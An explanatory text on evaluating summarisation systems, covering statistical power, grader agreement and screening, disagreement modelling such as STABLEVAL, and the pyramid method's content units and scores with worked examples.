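Nenkova's analysis of the DUC scores tested which differences between systems were statistically significant. The 2004 task was to summarise each of 50 sets of articles in 100 words. The best of the 17 automatic entries had an average coverage of 0.30. After allowing for the number of comparisons, it was significantly better than only eight of the others, and not significantly better than three systems that scored 0.26. People's summaries scored between 0.38 and 0.50. Every person was significantly better than every automatic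 entry, except that the lowest-scoring person was not significantly better than the best system.

Human-written summaries no longer reliably score higher than machine-written ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers compare human-written references with summaries by five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human references won between 66% and 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the dataset, and the order of the models changed from one dataset to another. But in *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three students usually gave four older models higher scores than human writers, and Zhang and colleagues' graders were evenly divided. These studies used different articles, writers, instructions and graders, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the conflict.

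### How many inputs and graders are enough?

Detecting a small difference takes far more data than detecting a large one. In the earlier example, 25 sets of articles made it fairly safe to rank A above B when the true gap was 5 points. If the gap were 1 point, the same confidence would require 625 sets, because dividing the gap by 5 multiplies the number needed by 5 squared, or 25.

Few studies come close to that. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a survey in which the median human evaluation of generated text covered 100 items and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to estimate the power of such studies, meaning the probability that they will detect a real difference. A typical study, in which three people rate each of 100 items,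 has too little power unless the systems differ by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 of a point on the usual five-point scale), given the variation between graders and items that Card and colleagues found in most of their data. Detecting a difference of 0.05, or 0.2 of a point, would require ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items even if graders varied relatively little.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If a small study finds a significant difference between two similar systems, that difference is probably exaggerated and may be in the wrong direction. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that high power is hard to reach when systems are similar in quality, but that larger samples raise it.

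When there are few graders, their personal preferences can also look like differences in quality between systems. Steen and Markert simulated this using the variation they had measured among their own graders, including preferences for particular systems. They made all the systems equally good on average, so a standard test should have found a difference only 5% of the time. When the same three people graded everything and the test treated their judgements as independent, it found a difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 graders the rate was still about 8%.

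One solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates each grader's strictness and preferences separately from the quality of the systems. Another is to divide the articles into blocks with different graders and use each block's average as a single observation. Both require knowing who graded what. In Steen and Markert's survey of 95 human evaluations from 2017 to 2019, only 26 fully reported who graded what, and 47 reported no statistical test.

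Studies give different advice about how many people should grade each summary because they hold different things constant. Card and colleagues recommend more graders per item, but they add ratings to the same 100 items, which costs more. Steen and Markert, like Riley and colleagues, found that one grader per summary is best for comparing systems. With a fixed budget, a second grade for an old summary uses money that could pay for a first grade for a summary of a new article, and adding articles helps to average out the differences between them. However, agreement on individual summaries can't be measured with only one grader for each, so an organiser may also want a small sample graded by more than one person.

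In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about small samples. They collected human preferences between three models on 100 inputs from each of three news datasets, then drew 1,000 smaller samples from each. They report that the same model always won with 50 inputs, but that the winner occasionally changed with 25.

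Fifty inputs may be enough when one model is clearly better, but not when two models are close. In one of Shaib and colleagues' comparisons, the winner received only 54% of preferences. If a model wins on 54 of 100 inputs, it will lose on most of a random sample of 50 about 16% of the time, or 24% if the same input can be drawn more than once. It is therefore surprising that none of the 1,000 samples of 50 reversed the result.

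The question that graders answer can matter even more. When Shaib and colleagues asked graders to imagine they were monitoring the news for important world events, the system that had won with 54% lost with 47%. The same model, StableLM, beat GPT-4 on 21% of inputs when graders gave their overall preference, but on 76% when they chose the summary that best captured the main details. Adding more inputs would not reconcile those two results, because the two questions measure different things.

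Repeating a study with new people is the most direct test of a ranking, but it is rare. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) repeated an evaluation in which people ranked fact-checking explanations from a gold standard and two models by how much the explanations covered. Using 40 inputs, they found slightly different results but reached the same main conclusions. This was an easier test than repeating a ranking of a dozen similar systems, because people ranked only three sets of explanations.

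A ranking can also become stable before the scores do. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, about 200 raters ranked five systems in nearly the same order as the full evaluation did. The scores were still highly uncertain, so small differences between neighbouring systems meant little.

How an organiser combines judgements can make close rankings more fragile. If three people label a summary acceptable or unacceptable and the majority decides, a two-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one, though replacing one person can reverse the two-to-one result. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how each grader tends to err and gives the summary partial credit according to how likely it is to be acceptable. The paper measures stability as the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all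 graders and the rankings from random subsets of them.

Bonagiri and colleagues argue that majority voting cannot be perfectly stable if even one item depends on a single vote. This holds only if the systems' scores are close enough for that item to change their ranking. The stability of their own method depends on whether its model of graders is correct. Riley and colleagues warn more generally that reducing the variation in a ranking could also move it further from the truth.

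### Changing the references for automatic metrics

Automatic metrics don't use a judge, but most need reference summaries. Casola and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters on SummEval, which has 11 human-written references for each of 100 articles. They picked one reference at random for each article, ranked 20 systems with each metric, and repeated this 100 times. They calculated Kendall's tau between every pair of rankings.

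The average tau was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and 0.38 for BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts shared words and phrases. It was 0.76 for METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and different forms of a word. BERTScore and BLEURT, which use language models to compare meaning, averaged 0.79 and 0.86. Changing the references would reverse the order of, on average, about 59 of the 190 pairs of systems under BLEU, 47 under ROUGE-1 and 13 under BLEURT.

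The DUC 2001 experiment does not show that human graders are much steadier than ROUGE, even though they can recognise the same fact in different words. Its correlation of 0.64 is equivalent to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.44, slightly lower than ROUGE-1's. But it came from 20 sets of articles rather than 100 single articles, so noise in the human scores had less chance to average out.

ROUGE-1's rankings of four language models were almost perfectly stable on another collection, from DUC 2004, with an average tau of 0.99. Casola and colleagues suggest this was because the summaries were extremely short, at no more than 75 characters. It probably also helped that the collection has 489 articles, nearly five times as many as they used from SummEval, and that the models were further apart. With all the references, the models' ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 37.4 to 47.7 on DUC 2004, but only from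 35.9 to 37.5 on SummEval.

Using several references for each article generally made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, when ROUGE used the best match among the references, it needed between five and ten of them to become as stable as BERTScore was with one. The pyramid method also relies on several references, but these results don't establish how many it needs. A stable metric is not necessarily accurate. With a single reference, BLEURT gave the steadiest rankings, but its scores for individual summaries usually agreed less with human scores than ROUGE's did.

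## Do experts agree more than crowd workers, and what raises agreement?

Experts do not always agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk) grade the same summaries. At first, the three experts agreed slightly less than the five crowd workers. The experts agreed more than the crowd workers only after rechecking their most unusual scores while able to see each other's.

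### The SummEval experiment

Fabbri and colleagues took 100 news articles and the summaries that 16 systems had produced for each. Every grader scored every summary they saw from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build into an organised whole.
- **Consistency:** the article supports everything in the summary.
- **Fluency:** each sentence reads well on its own.
- **Relevance:** the summary has the important content and little else.

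The crowd workers lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks, and earned about $12 an hour. The three experts had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups followed the same instructions.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. In a second round, the experts reviewed cases where their scores differed by more than two points. If two of the three experts were within a point of each other, the third reviewed their own score; otherwise, all three did. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71, which is above the 0.67 threshold that Nenkova and Passonneau cite but below the stricter and more customary 0.80.

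### Did the experts correct mistakes or copy each other?

Alpha can rise this much without many scores changing, because it depends on squared differences and the second round targeted the largest gaps. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 add nine times as much disagreement as scores of 5, 5 and 4.

Suppose two experts give a summary 5 for consistency and the third gives it 2. The third may have misread the article, and a second look would correct the score. But the third may instead be the only one who noticed a false date, and may raise the score after seeing the two 5s. The rule doesn't require the other two to recheck the article, so a mistake they share is likely to remain. Fabbri and colleagues recognised that seeing other scores could pull the experts towards the average, and encouraged them to remain critical.

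To separate the two explanations, the experts could have rescored the disputed summaries without seeing anyone's marks, or new experts could have settled the disputes. Fabbri and colleagues report neither check. Some of the rise probably reflects corrected mistakes, and the final scores may well be more accurate than the first. But 0.71 is a poor guide to how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone, and the first-round figure of 0.41 is a better one.

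Even after the second round, the experts disagreed most about coherence and relevance. These qualities also depend most on a grader's judgement, since two careful readers can differ over which facts in an article are important.

### What were the crowd workers agreeing about?

When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for each summary, the correlation between crowd workers and experts was close to zero. Random error can't explain this. If alpha roughly measures how well two graders' scores correlate, averages of five crowd workers and three experts should be reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.75, even using the experts' first-round alpha. Unless the calculation was wrong, the crowd workers shared a standard that the experts did not.

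Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace suggest what it might have been:

| Summary | Graders | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Reads as if a tourist fell over | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
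| Says the fall was "caught on camera camera camera" | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The experts lowered their scores for the quality that was at fault, while the crowd workers' averages hardly varied across qualities. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers based all four scores on an overall impression of each summary. Random clicking would also have produced flat averages near the middle of the scale, but it would have pushed alpha towards zero.

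They also say that the crowd workers mistook the repeated words for a problem of factual consistency. The scores don't really support this, since the workers gave that summary its lowest mark for fluency, though they didn't lower it by much.

A grader's overall impression of a summary may depend heavily on how well it reads. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010), crowd workers regraded summaries by eight systems from TAC 2009, which NIST's experts had already scored from 1 to 10. Two workers scored each summary and were paid 7 cents each. One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups gave it the highest score for linguistic quality, but for overall quality the experts ranked it sixth and the crowd workers ranked it first.

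This baseline accounts for most of the difference between the two rankings. Kendall's tau between them is 0.50 with the baseline and 0.81 without it. Gillick and Liu concluded that non-experts could not recover the experts' ranking, but the non-experts came fairly close on the systems that research groups had submitted. The baseline is still an important test because readability and content diverge most there. The workers were also at a disadvantage because they saw two reference summaries but not the source articles.

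The individual scores were very noisy. Two workers' overall scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average. There is no comparable figure for the experts because only one expert scored each summary. When an expert unknowingly scored two identical summaries, the scores matched in 119 of 226 cases and differed by about half a point on average, but experts should agree more with themselves than with another expert.

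Gillick and Liu also found that differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variation in the crowd's scores and 28% of the variation in the experts'. That comparison makes the crowd look worse than it was, because there were eight experts but roughly 130 workers, most of whom scored only a few summaries. Fitting a separate average for each worker would account for perhaps a third of the variation even if all the scores were random.

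### Choosing crowd workers who agree

Requiring a high approval rating does little to prevent careless work. Gillick and Liu admitted only workers with a rating of at least 96%, yet rejected nearly 30% of the completed tasks because the worker had spent less than 25 seconds on them. Many of these workers had given every summary a 10. Raising the pay from 7 to 10 cents made the problem worse, apparently because it attracted workers more interested in the money. Gillick and Liu also warned workers that they would reject scores far from other workers' average, which gives workers a reason to guess what scores others will give.

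Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, screened workers before giving them the main task. They recruited 200 people with approval ratings of at least 99% and used examples to teach them six qualities of summaries. The workers then gave yes-or-no judgements on three summaries, which the researchers compared with their own answers. Of the 200, 62 failed an attention check and only 26 did well enough to continue. In the next stage, 12 people finished a longer task, rating 40 summaries for how well they captured the important content. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each successful worker.

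Eight of the 12 then judged how much of one summary's information appeared in another, a task much like coverage scoring. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the screening.

Filtering the unscreened workers' scores afterwards was less effective. Removing people who had worked too fast or done too few tasks made almost no difference. A statistical filter that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of agreement raised alpha to 0.75 at its strictest setting, but left scores for only 18 of the 30 tasks, with an average of 1.2 workers on each. Because this filter keeps workers who agree with each other, it is bound to increase agreement whether or not they are right.

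Screening did not clearly make the scores more accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to rule out either a strong relationship or none. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, so the experts' scores were not just noise. All the screened workers had made at most one mistake on the entry test, judged against the researchers' answers, but passing a short test does not guarantee that workers will apply the same standard to a different task.

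Zhang and colleagues also report that the screened workers agreed with each other more than experts did on the 40 summaries. Cohen's kappa reached 0.55 for the best pair of workers and 0.27 among three researchers. The comparison favors the workers, since the highest kappa among 66 pairs will usually exceed the highest among three. Still, the result is further evidence that expertise doesn't guarantee agreement.

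### Training graders and checking their work

Graders' habits matter even more when their choices are used to train a model, because the model's summaries will come to reflect those habits. OpenAI ran into this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where graders picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. Two graders made the same choice 46% of the time, and a grader and a researcher only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the graders often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, and the quality of the models suffered.

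For the next project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) put much more work into training and monitoring the graders. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, which removed the incentive to rush. The researchers gave the graders detailed instructions, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room, and kept measuring how often each grader agreed with the researchers. They collected 64,832 choices between pairs of summaries.

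On a subset of these comparisons, graders agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree 50% of the time. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, agreement between graders and researchers was 0.54, compared with 0.17 in the earlier project.

Training can't account for all of that improvement. The task had also changed from four options to two, and the agreement rate left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. The researchers also kept only graders who agreed with them often enough, which would itself raise the graders' agreement with them.

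The researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons even though they had written the instructions, so no amount of training in those instructions was likely to produce complete agreement. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. As with SummEval's second round, the increase could mean that discussion exposed mistakes or that somebody gave way.

Taking the majority choice of three graders raised agreement with the researchers slightly, from 72% for one grader to 77%. If each grader had disagreed with the researchers independently and at the same rate on every comparison, the majority would have agreed with them about 81% of the time. Some disagreements were therefore probably shared among graders, or came from pairs that were too close to call.

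Graders can also agree because they share a preference, such as one for longer summaries. The trained models wrote longer summaries than Reddit users had written of their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues found that allowing for length reduced the graders' preference for the models' summaries by about five percentage points, though graders still preferred the largest model's about 65% of the time. The rate of agreement can't show whether a longer summary is better, because that depends on what the reader wants.

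### Three causes of disagreement

Graders may disagree because one of them was careless, the criterion was vague, or they value different things. A remedy for one cause may not fix another, and may even hide it.

| Cause | Typical sign | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scores arrive faster than anyone could read, or a grader contradicts an earlier score | Screening, attention checks, a second look, averaging over more graders | A longer definition that nobody reads |
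| Vague criteria | The same graders agree on one quality but not on another | Examples, training, narrower questions | Replacing the graders |
| Different views | Graders are each consistent but still differ after discussing the case | Choosing graders who represent the intended readers, and reporting how far they differ | Pressing them to reach a consensus |

*MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good evidence about vague criteria, because the same two people judged everything. They read the abstracts of 20 melanoma trials and marked which sentences dealt with each of 16 aspects, such as the participants, the treatment and the side effects. Their average kappa was 0.80. It was at least 0.93 for blinding, funding and registration, but only 0.44 for the comparator (the treatment a trial compares with the new one).

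A registration number is easy to recognise, but the comparator is harder to identify when one group gets two drugs and the other gets only one of them, because both groups share a drug. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, since the same two people annotated both funding and comparators. Chu and colleagues attribute the low agreement on comparators to ambiguity in the trials, and a rule for handling combined treatments would probably raise agreement more than a new annotator would. The kappa for any single aspect is imprecise, though, because it is based on only 20 abstracts.

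In the same study, two reviewers rated the finished annotations for completeness and conciseness and gave the same score 92.1% of the time. The average scores were above 4.6 out of 5, so much of this agreement could have come from both reviewers giving 5s.

Graders may disagree widely even with detailed criteria. In *LOOMSUM*, Zhou, You and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators whether the source supported individual claims from machine-written summaries of financial reports. The annotators worked through a checklist and then scored each claim from 1 to 5.

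| What they judged | Claims | All three gave the same score | All within one point | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the numbers were right | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.60 |
| Whether the source supported the analysis | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.48 |
| Whether the summary linked numbers to the right explanations | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.53 |

Alpha is lower than the raw agreement partly because it corrects for chance agreement, which matters most when scores bunch together. The size of the disagreements also matters. For the analysis, the annotators differed by one point on only 3.5% of claims, but by two or more on 24.6%. In most of these disagreements, one annotator must have found evidence that another missed, or they disagreed about what counts as support.

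Discussion should resolve the first kind of dispute, because the annotator who found the evidence can point to it. For the second kind, graders need a clearer rule or have to accept that informed readers differ. Zhou and colleagues had the annotators discuss only claims that had received both a 1 and a 5, and calculated alpha from the scores given before discussion, so their figures are best compared with the 0.41 from SummEval's first round, not the 0.71 from its second.

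Real differences of view are the hardest cause of disagreement to identify, because they look like the effect of a vague criterion until somebody clarifies it and the graders still disagree. One reader may want a summary to give the main event in a sentence, and another may want the figures. If both kinds of reader will use the system, the average of their scores reflects neither preference well. A developer who trains the graders until they agree is choosing one preference over the other.

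### Modelling disagreement instead of voting

A majority vote treats all graders as equally reliable. STABLEVAL, the alternative from Bonagiri and colleagues, assumes that every summary has a true but unknown level of quality, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each summary's level, and assume that every grader is nearly always right.
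2. Calculate the probability of each level for each summary, given the labels it received and the graders' estimated error rates.
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each grader gives each label to summaries of each level. A lenient grader, for example, will often call partly correct summaries correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
5. Give each summary the average credit for its possible levels, weighted by their probabilities. The levels might be worth 0, 0.5 and 1. A system's score is the average over its summaries.

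For step 2, the probability of a level is proportional to how common that level is, multiplied by the probability that each grader would give the label they gave:

P(level | labels) ∝ P(level) × P(label from grader 1 | level) × P(label from grader 2 | level) × …

Suppose there are only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, and they are equally common. Two lenient graders each approve 90% of acceptable summaries and 60% of unacceptable ones. A strict grader approves 60% of acceptable summaries and 5% of unacceptable ones. If both lenient graders approve a summary and the strict one rejects it, these labels have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.324 if the summary is acceptable and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.342 if it isn't. The summary therefore has a 49% chance of being acceptable and gets 0.49 of a point, whereas a majority vote would have given it the full point.

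Bonagiri and colleagues removed some of the graders at random and measured how much the systems' ranks changed. The method helped most on MT-Bench, a collection of judgements of chatbot answers in which graders were unanimous on only 16.6% of items. There, the average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.20, compared with 0.26 for majority voting. Both methods ranked the six systems in the same order when they used all the graders.

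The method made no improvement on summaries. In one collection, 169 crowd workers checked the facts in summaries from two systems, and one system was so far ahead that the ranking was perfectly stable under either method. In a small medical collection, with two graders and 39 summaries, ranks varied slightly more than under majority voting (0.59 against 0.50). Scores from only two graders give very little information about which of them is making the mistakes.

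The method also assumes that graders err independently once a summary's true level is fixed. If they share a bias, their agreement will look like reliability. For example, if most of a panel had shared the crowd's liking for Gillick and Liu's readable baseline, an expert who marked it down for its content would have looked unreliable.

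## How does the pyramid method score a summary?

The pyramid method scores a summary by the facts it contains, each weighted by the number of reference summaries that mention it. Nenkova and Passonneau based it on how people write summaries, whereas training graders and modelling their errors are ways to get better opinions from people. They treated the differences between good writers' summaries as information about importance. With six writers, for example, a fact that all of them mention is probably essential, and a good summary can probably omit a fact that only one mentions.

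The method still needs human judgement, but an annotator only decides whether two phrases express the same fact. That question is narrower than how good a summary is or what percentage of a given clause it expresses.

### Finding the content units

In 1993 José Ignacio López, a senior purchasing executive at General Motors (GM), left for Volkswagen (VW), and a case of alleged industrial espionage followed. Nenkova and colleagues use six people's summaries of articles about the case to show how an annotator finds shared facts. All six mention the move, in very different words, and three also say when it happened:

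| Summary | Words that express "Lopez left GM for VW" | Words that express "Lopez changes employers in March 1993" |
|---|---|---|
| A | "the hiring of Jose Ignacio Lopez, an employee of GM … by VW" | |
| B | "he left GM for VW" | |
| C | "He left GM for VW" | "in March, 1993" |
| D | "recruitment of GM's … Jose Ignacio Lopez" | |
| E | "left his job … to become Volkswagen's … director" | "On March 16, 1993" |
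| F | "Lopez … GM … moved to VW" | "In March 1993" |

Each of the two facts is a summary content unit (SCU), a piece of meaning no bigger than a clause. The phrases that express it are its contributors, and the annotator writes a label that states what the contributors have in common. The first SCU has six contributors, so its weight is 6, and the second has a weight of 3. The rest of these sentences, such as the mention in D and F of seven colleagues who left with López, goes into other SCUs.

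Contributors don't have to match exactly or make sense alone. The sentence from summary D leaves out who recruited López, so the annotator infers it from the rest of that summary. Summary E gives the day as well as the month, but still counts towards the second unit. Alone, "in March, 1993" could be the date of any event, so the annotator also uses the label to remember which event the date belongs to.

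Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, give detailed instructions for this work:

1. Number the sentences in all the reference summaries, and note misspelt names and trivial differences between figures. Debts of $2.1 billion and $2.2 billion, for example, can both count as $2 billion.
2. Take a sentence from one summary and look through the others for phrases that share some of its meaning. Group these phrases as a provisional unit.
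3. Write a label for the unit and check every phrase against it. Remove any phrase that doesn't fit, and create a second unit if several phrases share a further fact.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the text belongs to a unit. Divide material that appears in only one summary into clauses, each of which is a unit of weight 1.
5. Sort the units into tiers, with the heaviest at the top.

A unit can change a lot during annotation. In one of Passonneau and Nenkova's examples, four summaries described China's arrest of dissidents who had tried to found a political party. The annotator started with a phrase about the government's intention to suppress the new party, then added three statements that China would not allow a multiparty system. These three had more in common with each other than with the first phrase, so the annotator moved that phrase to another unit and replaced it with a better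 match from later in the same summary. Three of the four statements named President Jiang Zemin as the speaker, while the fourth mentioned only the government. The annotator therefore ended up with one unit of weight 4, that the Chinese authorities had spoken out against a multiparty system, and another of weight 3, that the speaker was Jiang.

The instructions favour heavier units where there is a choice. Annotators may ignore small differences, such as whether the authorities "harassed" or "intimidated" the dissidents' lawyers. They may also count a fact that a writer only implied, if they are confident the writer meant it and counting it adds to a unit's weight.

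The pyramid gets its shape because many facts appear in only one reference and few appear in all of them. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, describes 20 pyramids, each built from seven 250-word references. The average pyramid had 120 units, of which 73 had a weight of 1 and two had a weight of 7.

Once the pyramid exists, an annotator reads each peer summary, selects any words that express one of the pyramid's units, and links them to that unit. A unit is present or absent, with no partial credit. Passonneau and Nenkova counted repeated information only once, which mattered because about 30% of the machine-written summaries in DUC 2003 contained unnecessary repetition.

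When research groups shared the work at DUC in 2007, NIST estimated that it took about four to six hours to build one pyramid and seven hours to annotate a set of 13 peer summaries. Annotators can reuse the pyramid for any number of later systems, but they have to read every new peer summary. Cost and the need for expertise remain the usual reasons for trying to automate the method, according to *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024).

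### The original and modified scores

Both versions of the pyramid score divide the weight of the units in the summary being scored by the greatest weight an ideal summary could have. They differ in how many units the ideal summary contains.

Let n be the number of tiers, |Tᵢ| the number of units in the tier of weight i, and Dᵢ the number of those units that the peer expresses. The peer's total weight is

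D = 1 × D₁ + 2 × D₂ + … + n × Dₙ

Units that aren't in the pyramid have a weight of zero. An ideal summary of X units takes everything from the top tier, then everything from the next, and so on until it has X units. If j is the lowest tier it draws from, its weight is

Max(X) = [the sum of i × |Tᵢ| for all tiers above j] + j × [X − the number of units in all tiers above j]

The two scores are then

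original score = D / Max(number of units in the peer)

modified score = D / Max(average number of units in a reference)

Suppose four people have written reference summaries, and an annotator has compared a peer with the resulting pyramid:

| Weight | Units in the pyramid | Units the peer expresses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 0 (not in the pyramid) | | 1 |

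The peer's five units have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 12. An ideal five-unit summary would contain both units of weight 4 and three of weight 3, for a total of 17. The original score is therefore 12/17, or 0.71.

The modified score depends on the average number of units per reference. A unit of weight 4 appears in four references, a unit of weight 3 in three, and so on, so the four references contain 2 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 6 × 2 + 12 × 1 = 44 units in total, an average of 11 each. An ideal summary of 11 units would contain the top two tiers and five units of weight 2, for a total weight of 8 + 12 + 10 = 30. The modified score is 12/30, or 0.40.

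Published modified scores may use a different average. The formula in the DUC 2005 paper divides the number of distinct units by the number of references, so a unit that appears in all seven references counts once instead of seven times. That gives an average of 17 units per reference, whereas counting every appearance would give 32. In the worked example, the DUC formula would give 24/4 = 6 units, a maximum weight of 20 and a modified score of 0.60 instead of 0.40. The choice of average hardly matters when comparing systems on one topic, since they share a denominator, but it matters when comparing scores from different studies.

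### What the two scores reward

The original score resembles precision, the share of what a system produced that was worth producing. It falls when a peer uses a light unit while heavier ones are still available. The modified score resembles recall, the share of what a system should have produced that it did produce. Some changes to the worked example show the difference:

| Peer | Original score | Modified score |
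|---|---|---|
| The peer above | 12/17 = 0.71 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| The same peer with one more unit, of weight 1 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 13/30 = 0.43 |
| The same peer with ten more units that aren't in the pyramid | 12/35 = 0.34 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
| A peer with one unit of weight 4 and nothing else | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/30 = 0.13 |

A system could get a perfect original score by reporting just one fact, if every reference mentioned it. The modified score has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalise irrelevant material. NIST's word limits reduced this problem, since a system that used words on irrelevant facts had fewer left for important ones. Without a word limit, a peer that expressed all 24 units would have a modified score of 44/30, or 1.47. Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge that the score can exceed 1 in theory, but say that it never does in practice, even for human-written summaries.

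They also define precision and recall without weights. In the example, four of the peer's five units are in the pyramid, so its precision is 4/5, or 0.80. The pyramid has 24 units, so the peer's recall is 4/24, or 0.17. Both figures would be the same if all four units had a weight of 1, so they don't reflect the differences in importance that the pyramid was meant to capture. Unweighted recall is also low for everyone, since even a reference of average length would contain only 11 of the 24 units.

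The modified score needs less annotation because its denominator depends only on the references. To calculate the original score, an annotator has to count all the units in the peer, including those that match nothing in the pyramid. Machine-written summaries often contain whole sentences with no match, and it isn't obvious how many units a long sentence contains. If a second annotator divided the one unmatched unit in the example into three, the peer would have seven units instead of five, and its original score would fall from 0.71 to 12/22, or 0.55. The modified score would still be 0.40. Passonneau and colleagues found that dividing unmatched text into units was tedious for annotators, who did it very inconsistently.

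In DUC 2005 the choice of score made little difference to the ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.90, and the same six systems ranked highest in both, although system 14 came first by the original score and system 10 by the modified one. The following year the organisers used only the modified score, as Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues report in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*. In later work, "pyramid score" often refers to this version. For example, *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes the pyramid score as essentially "recall-style", while noting that some variants try to account for precision.

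A good summary can score well below 1 on either measure. In 2005, summaries by two people were graded alongside the systems' summaries. The two people had average modified scores of 0.48 and 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best system.

### Several good summaries, and the facts a weak one lacks

A pyramid allows more than one ideal summary. If the top tier has two units and the next has four, an ideal summary of four units contains both units from the top tier and any two from the next. There are six ways to choose those two, and all six summaries would score 1.

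Weaker summaries can also tie, which is less desirable. In the worked example, a peer with both units of weight 4, two of weight 2 and one unmatched unit would score the same as a peer with all four units of weight 3 and one unmatched unit, because each has a total weight of 12. The second peer leaves out both of the facts that every writer included. The tie depends on the choice of weights. Nenkova and Passonneau call the number of references the most natural weight but say that the method doesn't require it. Squaring the weights would put the first peer ahead, by 40 to 36.

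Because the score comes from a list of facts, a developer can also see what a summary left out. Nenkova and Passonneau give an example from a set of articles about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines in 1998. One of NIST's writers, A, scored 0.76 against a pyramid built from three other people's summaries, and included three of the four facts that all three had mentioned. Against a pyramid built from nine summaries, A's score fell to 0.52. Four heavily weighted facts were missing:

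- The airline had negotiated with Cathay Pacific for help.
- The negotiations collapsed.
- They collapsed partly because the airline refused to cut jobs.
- President Estrada brokered an agreement to end the shutdown.

An overall rating of 3 out of 5 would not have shown A, or the developer of a system with the same gaps, what to add.

The same articles show how much a single reference can distort a score. In DUC 2003 the grader used only writer H's summary, and gave system 17 a coverage score of 0.25 and system 6 a 0.10. Passonneau and Nenkova's pyramid, built from four summaries including H's, reversed the order, with original scores of 0.26 for system 17 and 0.64 for system 6. System 17's summary began by saying that Christmas is a sacred holiday in the Philippines, but it also described a deal with the airline's unions that H had covered in detail. System 6's summary began with the airline's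 debt, which all four writers mentioned, but gave most of its space to the talks with Cathay Pacific, which two of the other writers had included but H had not. Passonneau and Nenkova thought system 6's summary was more helpful, but they had designed the method and were not judging blind.

### Does frequency measure importance?

The weights assume that the more writers include a fact, the more important it is. With only a few references, chance strongly affects these weights. If half of all competent writers would include a fact, the chance that it appears in exactly one of four references is 25%, in all four 6%, and in none 6%. The same fact could therefore have any weight from 0 to 4. Chance probably affected the weights of the four facts that A left out, which were also in the pyramid built from three summaries but had relatively low weights there.

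Passonneau and Nenkova call frequency only indirect evidence of importance, and they tried another way to measure importance. They asked people to write new 100-word summaries on two topics after reading the four existing summaries, with or without the original articles. Occasionally, all the new summaries included a fact that only one of the original writers had mentioned. Passonneau and Nenkova suggest that the fact's weight had been low by accident. However, the new writers had read that fact in a short summary, where it would have stood out more than it did among ten articles, and this may partly explain why they all included it.

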